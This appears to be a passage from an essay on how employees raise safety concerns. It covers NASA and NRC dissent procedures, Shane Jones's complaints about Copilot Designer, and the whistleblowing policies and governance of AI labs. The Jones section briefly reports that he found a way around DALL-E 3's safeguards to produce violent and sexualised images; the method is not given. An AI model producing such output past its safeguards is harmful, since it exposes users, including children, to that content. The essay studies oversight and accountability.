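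Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, did not poll the engineers before agreeing to recommend the launch.

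This refusal was inadequate, although it came with reasons. NASA was Thiokol's most important customer for the boosters and clearly wanted to launch, so the four managers were not impartial. They also reversed the usual burden of proof. Boisjoly later complained that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove it was safe. Nobody told the seven crew members about the argument.

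The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers were still opposed. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. So although the engineers had been overruled, the channels were not exhausted, because the people with the power to stop the launch had not heard their objections. Boisjoly can hardly be blamed for that, since he was in Utah, working for a contractor, with no recognised route to those officials and only hours to find one.

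In July 1985, six months before the Challenger disaster, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, warning that a seal failure could cost lives. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but its members complained that they could not get the support they needed, and the shuttle kept flying. A partial response like this may be more dangerous than a refusal, because it gives an employee a reason to keep waiting.

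### Procedures for expert dissent

NASA now has a written procedure for engineers in Boisjoly's position. Under its rules for managing space flight programmes, NPR 7120.5, a member of a team who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or register a formal dissent. A formal dissent goes through these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations.
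2. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. If there is no time to write, they present the disagreement orally and document it afterwards.
4. Management gives the dissenter a written decision, which goes into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upwards, as far as NASA's administrator.

Notifying a second level is meant to prevent what went wrong in 1986, when the managers who had overruled the objection also controlled whether anyone above them heard of it. After losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, NASA also began funding its technical authorities (the engineers and safety specialists who must agree to risky decisions) independently of the projects they review. Its policy also requires the people who will face a risk to their own safety, or someone who speaks for them, to formally consent to it. That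 partly answers Martin and Schinzinger's objection for astronauts, but it does nothing for people on the ground, and nobody could apply it to everyone an AI model might endanger.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a more elaborate process for what it calls differing professional opinions. An employee is expected to try informal discussion first. She then submits a written statement describing the prevailing view, her own view and what could happen if the agency does not adopt hers. A manager appoints a panel of people who were not involved in the original decision, including one from a list she proposes. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of her concerns. The panel then investigates and reports to a senior manager, who gives her a written decision. She can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

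Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that critical equipment could survive the shaking nearby faults might produce. The panel disagreed with him, a senior manager accepted the panel's conclusion in May 2014, and the agency rejected his appeal that September. The plant kept running throughout. The press reported Peck's objection in August, before the appeal ended, and the agency later published the case file.

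Peck received about as thorough a refusal as an organisation can give. Other experts might still think he was right, but he could not reasonably have said that nobody competent had considered his argument. Publication also reduced the need for a leak, because people living near the plant could read both sides. But the process took more than a year, and filing an objection did not suspend the decision. Ruth would need something faster, closer to NASA's oral procedure, perhaps with a rule that delays a launch by a few days when a qualified employee dissents. She would also benefit from choosing one panel member, since a lab could otherwise fill the panel with people who wanted the launch.

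### Shane Jones and Microsoft

Without such a procedure, an employee has to improvise. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. It ran on DALL-E 3, a model made by OpenAI. He found what he believed was a way around the model's safeguards, and he later got the product to make violent and sexualised images from innocent requests. He took his concerns through these steps:

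| Date | What Jones did | What answer he got |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2023 | Reported the flaw to Microsoft | Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Reported it to OpenAI | None, by his account |
| Mid-December 2023 | Posted an open letter asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 | Microsoft's legal department told him to delete it. He did, and by his account never received the explanation he asked for |
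| January 2024 | Wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | Both companies told reporters that his technique did not get past their safety systems |
| December 2023 to March 2024 | Urged Microsoft to withdraw the product, or at least add warnings and stop rating its app as suitable for everyone | Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but kept the product available |
| 6 March 2024 | Published letters to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's board | Microsoft said it had strong internal reporting channels. Within days it blocked some of the requests he had complained about |

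Microsoft's first answer was reasonable but insufficient. OpenAI had made the model, and Microsoft said that one of its senior product leaders had also passed on his report, but Microsoft ran the product and could have withdrawn it whatever OpenAI did. The companies' statement that his technique had failed could have adequately answered his first report if someone had given it to him in December with the test results. It would not have answered his later complaint about what the product produced without any special technique.

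Jones wrote to the board and the FTC on the same day, so the directors had no chance to reply before he went outside. By De George's standard, he had skipped the last step. But he had been asking for three months, children could use the product in the meantime, and he wanted modest changes, such as a new age rating, that managers below the board could have made in an afternoon, so reporting to the regulator was justified by then. Publishing both letters at once is harder to defend, because giving the board a week's notice would have done little harm. But Microsoft changed the product only after the press published the images, which suggests that publicity prompted the change when his internal reports had not. This isn't proof, because Microsoft said it was continually adjusting its safeguards.

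### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's managers, unlike Jones's, apparently shared his view of the danger. Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and on 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to build such AI first because no one else would act responsibly.

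Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably act as intended), called him "correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. On 12 September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

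Coxon may never have made an internal report. He does not mention raising the matter with a manager, the safety staff or the board in his posts or in his interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Neither does a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him and discussed the case in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Coxon wrote that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fear privately, but nothing he has published shows that he asked Anthropic to do anything in particular and was refused. He had little time to ask, since he told Mills that he had worked there for only four months.

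It is also unclear what he would have reported. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, though he feared that it would, so there was no missing test for Compliance to look for. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he knew. His posts also contained no technical secrets, and the case for keeping a concern inside the company is much weaker when an employee gives an opinion about his industry than when he hands over documents.

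If Coxon did not report internally, his best excuse is that the people he would have told already agreed with him. Managers who share his fear don't need to be told about the danger, and they aren't likely to talk him out of his view. Hubinger's reply came after Coxon had gone public, so it can't have justified skipping the channel, but the private conversations he described could have. The excuse is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, where by Coxon's own account many people had not grasped the danger and might have learned from a colleague's explanation. The managers' agreement also does not show how the board would respond.

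Amodei's reply is hard to classify because he accepted the concern but rejected the strongest remedy. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. As Paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei's essay of 12 September said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", though it was too early to judge that one day after the essay. Still, the contrast between Coxon's proposal and Amodei's reply is a fair warning to other employees that a chief executive's agreement is an adequate answer only if the company acts on it. An employee who receives such a reply should ask what the company will do differently, and by when.

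### When the obstacle is competition

According to the reporter on PBS News Hour, Coxon believed that competition, including with China, prevented any private company from doing this safely. If so, Anthropic's managers could accept his entire warning and still be unable to give him what he wanted.

How far this is true depends on what the labs want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two labs gets 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. If a lab gets 4 for racing while the other slows down, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and only an outside authority that can punish racing will stop them. If it gets 2 instead, because it would rather be safe than win, each lab prefers to slow down as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. In that case, assurance that the other lab will slow down matters more than punishment.

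*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said within days of Coxon's resignation that AI development needed to slow down. If they were sincere, the labs may be closer to the second case. A public warning can help there because, unlike a confidential report to one lab's compliance department, it lets each company see that its rival's staff and leaders are worried too. A confidential report is no better in the first case, since the compliance department has no power over the other lab.

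Even so, Coxon could ask Anthropic internally to promise to slow down if named competitors did, give outside evaluators more access, or support a law that would bind everyone. Gonzales notes that the company already favoured legally enforceable ways for developers to coordinate. Coxon could also ask it to re-examine its beliefs about its rivals. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If that is right, the managers were mistaken about the facts, and a well-argued memo from someone who had just spent years at OpenAI was an unusually good way to correct them.

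We should be wary of accepting competition as an excuse, because nearly every company that neglects safety can plead it. Ford had rivals when it sold the Pinto, and Thiokol had a customer to keep. It helps to ask whether a proposed step would reduce the danger even if only this company took it. Running Ruth's missing test would reduce the danger, so neither she nor her lab can say that competition makes an internal report pointless. Abandoning frontier research might not help if a less careful lab then took the lead, and an employee who wants the whole industry to abandon it has nobody inside the company to ask. The internal-first condition should therefore apply separately to each remedy. Coxon should have asked Anthropic to take the steps it could take alone, unless he had already done so privately. But he did not have to wait for its answer before publicly calling for an agreement among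 labs or a temporary ban, since no one at Anthropic could grant either.

Legislators can bind every lab in their territory at once, so they are the natural audience for a warning like Jacob Coxon's. He testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) described a proposal before the council to give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after reported violations. Coxon had not reported a violation, so such a law would not have paid him anything.

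## What internal channels do AI labs offer, and who controls them?

Coxon wanted changes across the industry, but most employees with a safety concern want something from their own lab, such as a test or a delay. Whether they can get it by reporting internally depends on who receives the report and who has power over that person. OpenAI has published its main policy on internal reports, and Anthropic has published part of its own. The other large labs have published much less.

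### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The policy OpenAI adopted in January 2026 separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, for example because its safeguards are too weak. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief. An employee can therefore report a danger even if no one has broken a rule, although several whistleblower laws would not protect her for making such a report.

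OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, the legal department, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, the company's hotline. Under its policy, OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion, with Compliance and the Integrity Line as a backup. The hotline accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI cannot see the technical data that might identify the sender, but Compliance can send the sender questions through the hotline.

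OpenAI handles a report of misconduct in these steps:

1. The company acknowledges the report.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
3. The investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another suitable team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
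5. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome" and any discipline.
6. The company tells the employee that it has resolved the issue, with as much detail as privacy and the law allow.
7. After complaints about retaliation, harassment and similar matters, it may check on her 30 to 45 days later.

A safety concern does not go through these steps, and the policy states that Compliance's review of it is not a formal investigation. The employee is told when the review ends but is not guaranteed the reasons for its conclusion. At OpenAI, Ruth would have another reason to report the missing weapons test as misconduct too, because a credible allegation of misconduct is assigned an investigator.

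The policy has no separate procedure for complaints about executives. The conflict check should keep the accused person's allies off the case, and the company may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. But the investigator still has to agree on the outcome with a manager. For a complaint about a vice president, that manager could be the chief executive. Only the board is senior to the chief executive, and the policy does not specify that the board would take over a complaint about him.

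OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, but not to the press. It lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, and only its appendix for staff in the EU describes when the law may protect a public disclosure. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An engineer in San Francisco who gave a journalist confidential documents would therefore probably be breaking company rules even if she had first tried every internal channel, though having tried them may justify her morally.

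### What OpenAI changed

Under the policy that OpenAI (2024) published in October, an employee who objected to a launch without alleging misconduct had to take her concern to the teams responsible for the subject, which might include the people who had made the decision. The 2026 version lets her go to Compliance instead. It also sets target times for replying to reports of misconduct and drops the request that employees not conduct their own review.

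However, OpenAI's new policy omits some earlier promises. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The new policy does not repeat that ban and relies on the hotline's technical protections. The earlier version also described a process for escalating certain concerns directly to the Audit Committee, whereas under the new one the company "may" notify the committee. OpenAI's practice may be the same as before, but employees now have fewer written commitments to hold it to.

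### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety commitments

Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns on its website: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, first published in 2023.

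In December 2025, Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that these rules are not a complete whistleblowing policy, because policies that were not public cover other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic wrote the rules for its employees and directors, but research partners and organisations that evaluate its models also seem able to use the channel. Anonymous reports go through software from NAVEX, an outside firm, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP.

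The officer may be the wrong person to judge some of these reports. Under the October 2024 version of the RSP, the officer and the chief executive both had to approve model deployments. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan took over as the officer that month. If Ruth worked at a lab with this arrangement and the officer had approved the launch without the weapons test, she would be complaining to one of the people who made the decision. In the 2024 version, Anthropic promised a way to escalate reports about the officer's conduct to one or more directors. That is more than OpenAI's policy specifies for an accused executive, though Anthropic has revised the RSP since then.

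Anthropic's description of its anonymous channel mentions only the voluntary RSP. The company has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, and a skipped test could breach that framework without breaching the RSP. SB 53 also requires Anthropic to accept anonymous reports of violations of the act, so the company presumably has a way to do so, but its website does not explain how.

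### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Much of what is known about the other labs comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025. Google DeepMind answered that Google's code of conduct was public and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. On paper, its deadlines were the strongest in the survey. It said it acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives an update within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. It also said that if it misses a deadline, employees may go to senior leadership, the board, regulators or other outside parties. Under such a rule, employees know in advance how long they have to wait for a response before taking a report elsewhere. But Google keeps the underlying policies internal, so outsiders can't check the wording.

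xAI's answers described a much thinner system. Its policy covered violations of the law but not breaches of the company's own safety framework, and its list of recipients included managers, the legal department, HR and public authorities, but no director. When the institute asked which of seven forms of retaliation the policy explicitly prohibited, including dismissal and demotion, xAI chose "none of the above".

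The survey does not include answers from Meta. In January 2026, AIWI listed Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies, although Meta does have a public code of conduct. Microsoft also publishes a general code, which directs staff to a website and phone line that accept anonymous reports. Shane Jones's case suggests that a general code does not guarantee a technical complaint will reach someone who can both understand it and withdraw the product.

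The survey also asked how independent the investigators were. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the strongest answer, that investigators can open a case against senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. That answer may be less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's policy requires investigators to agree the outcome of an inquiry with a manager, even if they are free to start one.

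### OpenAI's safety committees

Two bodies at OpenAI can consider a safety concern that Compliance escalates, one of which is the internal Safety Advisory Group. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023, the company's leadership also appointed the group's members. The group would therefore probably be a captured channel for a complaint about Altman.

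The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls it. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum with California's attorney general explicitly authorized the committee to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's oversight was a key part of the agreements with California and Delaware that allowed the restructuring. An employee could therefore persuade the committee to halt a release without having to show that anyone had broken a rule.

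The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined in September 2026. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, and the OpenAI Foundation said he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters in that job. With Kolter and Christiano as members, the committee can probably tell whether an engineer has misread a test log.

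Its independence is harder to assess. Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker it would be hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". That is a reason for caution, but although Altman can dismiss employees, he has no formal power to remove these directors, because the Foundation appoints and removes the company's board.

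OpenAI's reporting policy describes the committee as part of the company's board, while the Foundation describes it as one of its own. If the Foundation is right, a concern that Compliance sends to the committee reaches the nonprofit parent, even though the policy doesn't explicitly provide a route to the nonprofit.

OpenAI used to have a team to promote its mission of ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made the team's leader "chief futurist". The company's reporting policy encourages staff to speak up when a decision threatens the mission, but it names no separate body to hear them. An employee who thinks that a lawful and technically safe launch betrays the charter has to use the same channels as everyone else, and Compliance may well treat her complaint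 as a policy disagreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026, but its shareholders do not choose most of its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general vote for the other three, enough to decide those seats by itself.

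The trust has five seats. In October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported, its members were these four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

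The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve renewable one-year terms. Executives therefore can't simply dismiss a trustee who criticises them. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to offend the people who could offer it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, noted that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee.

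Anthropic describes the trust as providing "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the executives and replace directors, but they can't order a delay. Even the board's role in launches is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

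The trust's majority also depends on the trustees appointing directors to all its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the four trust-appointed seats on the board was vacant in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, such as one over whether to delay a launch, unless he had a conflict of interest.

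On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, even with every seat filled. Employees vote through a special class of shares that counts only on limited matters. These votes might help protect the trust from the founders, but they are of little use to a single employee who wants someone to look at her evidence.

The trust gets most of its information from the company. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and shares them with the board and the trustees, and independent outside parties can review them. According to loops, the company also had to notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An employee might notice an omission from a risk report that a trustee would miss, but none of the three channels on Anthropic's website leads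 to the trust.

### Five questions about the bodies at the top

The table covers what the companies have made public. Unpublished rules may give staff more than it shows.

| Body | Who appoints it? | Who can remove its members? | What reaches it without management's help? | Can it stop a launch? | Must it reply to the employee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | Presumably the Foundation's board | Nothing guaranteed, since Compliance chooses which concerns to pass on | Yes | No published duty |
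| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership, under the 2023 framework | Presumably the company's leadership | What its members see in their own work | No, it makes a recommendation | No published duty |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | Nothing guaranteed | No, but it can replace four of the seven directors | No published duty |
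| Anthropic's board | The trust elects four directors and the founders' votes decide three | The trust can remove its four, and a general vote presumably the others | Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer, as the 2024 RSP promised | Probably, through its authority over management | No published duty |

OpenAI's committee is the best of the four because only it has a clear, publicly stated power to stop a launch. But an employee can't be sure that the committee will see her report. If Ruth worked there, she should ask Compliance in writing to send her concern to the committee and confirm that it has.

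She could also write directly to Kolter. The reporting policy does not list directors among the recipients, and neither did the 2024 version. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that employees could report to a board member or board committee. If that is true, the policy should include this option, because an employee who relies on the policy alone could easily think she has to go through Compliance.

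### Outside assessments

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with contributions from whistleblowing scholars and lawyers. It judged the policy against the EU whistleblower directive and the principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, compared it with the company's answers to the Future of Life Institute, and made 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new time limits.

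The remaining gaps matter most to an employee whose concern has already been refused. AIWI found no right to appeal and no way for her to take the concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The policy also does not explain how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and the executives. AIWI noted that the policy does not commit to the monthly updates or quarterly briefings of directors that SB 53 requires, or to a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of this without mentioning it in the policy.

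AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has some interest in rewarding those that do. It argued that labs which had published nothing were unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. That is plausible, but the survey answers give a reason to doubt it. If Google DeepMind described its policy accurately, its staff have deadlines for a final outcome and a right to escalate when the company misses them, neither of which OpenAI's policy offers.

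The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a lab's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the lab has handled concerns. In its November 2025 assessment of transparency, it credited OpenAI with a public policy and found that Anthropic did not yet have one, though Anthropic published its rules on RSP breaches the following month. The institute's survey is useful because it asks every company the same 16 questions, but the companies choose their own answers from a list, which is a weakness. For example, in response to a question that mentioned both journalists and regulators, OpenAI chose the answer that it fully protects external disclosure. However, its attached note mentioned only government agencies, and its policy treats media leaks as misconduct.

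### Schuett's internal audit proposal

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* proposes that these companies set up internal audit teams like those in other industries. In the standard model, the teams that build a product manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. They could take employees' reports to the directors and also find safety practices that don't work.

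Such a team would give the employee a way to reach the directors. If Ruth told an auditor about the missing test, he could look for the results himself and report what he found to the board, without the agreement of the executive who had cancelled the test. He could not stop the launch himself, but he could inform the people who had the power to stop it.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. An auditor trained in finance might confirm that a file called "weapons test" existed without noticing that it described an earlier version of the model. A lab would therefore need auditors with technical training, and the board should decide their pay and dismissal.

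Anthropic's stock market listing does not solve the problem. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not require companies to have an internal audit function, though the New York Stock Exchange does. American law requires a listed company's audit committee to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, so Anthropic's staff should have a protected route to directors if they suspect false accounts. The law does not require an equivalent route for reporting a missing weapons test.

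### Why some policies stay private

The companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". In the later survey, Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, and it later did so in part. Google DeepMind pointed to its public code of conduct. A company could also reasonably argue that a published policy proves little about how it treats people, that preparing one for release takes time, and that critics may seize on a careless phrase.

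Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* gives some support to the first of these arguments. It notes that OpenAI published its 2024 policy after a damaging public row, and questions how much of it was public relations. A lab could publish an excellent policy and ignore it, but publication at least lets outsiders compare what the lab promised with what happens later. For example, they can see that OpenAI's policy no longer includes its ban on identifying anonymous reporters.

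xAI's reason is weaker, because employees are the people whom secrecy is most likely to harm. AIWI reports evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, and outside lawyers can find faults that staff would miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute notes, gives publishing the policy on a company's website as one way to make it readily available to workers. xAI signed the safety chapter of that code in 2025.

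Keeping these policies secret also makes it harder to judge an employee who has reported concerns outside the company. Her lawyer can read the policy if she kept a copy, but if the company accuses her of ignoring its channels, the public cannot find out which channels she had.

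## What did the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 show about boards?

The internal channels in De George's third condition end with the board of directors, because nobody inside an ordinary company can overrule it. In November 2023, senior staff at OpenAI took complaints about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to directors who had the power to dismiss him and owed no duty to investors. The directors dismissed him on a Friday, but by the following Wednesday he had his job back and three of the four who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, its leaders and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026.

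### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped the investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, and the subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $13 billion on these terms. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site, reported from the trial that Microsoft also gained a say in major decisions affecting its commercial use of the technology, but Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI.

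Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofit boards normally behave. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. OpenAI's bylaws made this easy by letting a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.

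In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman worked at the company, as did its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. If Sutskever sided with them, they had four of the six votes.

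At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so the same four people would have been one vote short. Three directors then left for various reasons. In his 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had in effect regarded the board as a captured channel for a complaint about Altman, and the three departures changed that without any change to the rules.

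Sutskever may have been too pessimistic about the earlier board. Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who left, considered Altman a friend, but Local News Matters (2026) reported her testimony that several incidents had made her doubt his candour. One was a proposal for OpenAI to buy large amounts of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had disclosed a financial interest. Zilis might have supplied a fifth vote or told Altman about the plan, and Sutskever had no safe way to find out which.

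The test that Delaware's courts use for shareholder suits would have been misleading here. Altman and Brockman were the subjects of the complaints, and Sutskever's job depended on Altman, so half of the directors would probably have counted as compromised, which is enough to excuse a shareholder from asking the board to act. But Sutskever made the complaints. A director who depends on the chief executive usually has a reason to protect him, but may also have seen the most of his conduct.

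### What Sutskever and Murati brought to the directors

Toner testified that one starting point for Altman's dismissal was Sutskever confiding his concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote them a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. He alleged on the first page of the Altman memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

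Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Before her evidence reached the board, she had tried the most direct internal channel by criticising Altman to his face. Sutskever's memo included her written review of Altman and a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". She said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

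Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email. He worried about leaks and believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Altman and Brockman were directors, so a letter to the whole board would have reached them both. The executives in charge of the ordinary channels, such as human resources, also worked under Altman.

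This fear had some basis, because the board's majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He also discussed with Sutskever whether she should leave the board. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported her leaving. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, his critics would have had three votes out of six.

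Sutskever had a grievance, since Altman had reportedly reduced his role at the company that October. His claims therefore needed careful checking, though the grievance was not a reason to dismiss them. He checked few of them himself. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job running the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He got both claims from Murati and did not check them with Brockman or with the executive who was her source on Altman. He testified that it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the other people he named in the memo.

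### What the directors had not heard

The memo was persuasive partly because the outside directors already doubted what Altman told them. McCauley testified that their concerns about him fell into three groups: resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of OpenAI's own senior leaders. Toner said, "I was used to the board not being informed about things." In interviews in 2024 and in her testimony, she gave these examples:

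- The board did not know in advance that OpenAI would release ChatGPT in November 2022.
- Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.
- He gave them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had.
- Microsoft released a version of an OpenAI model without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies that reviewed risky models before release.
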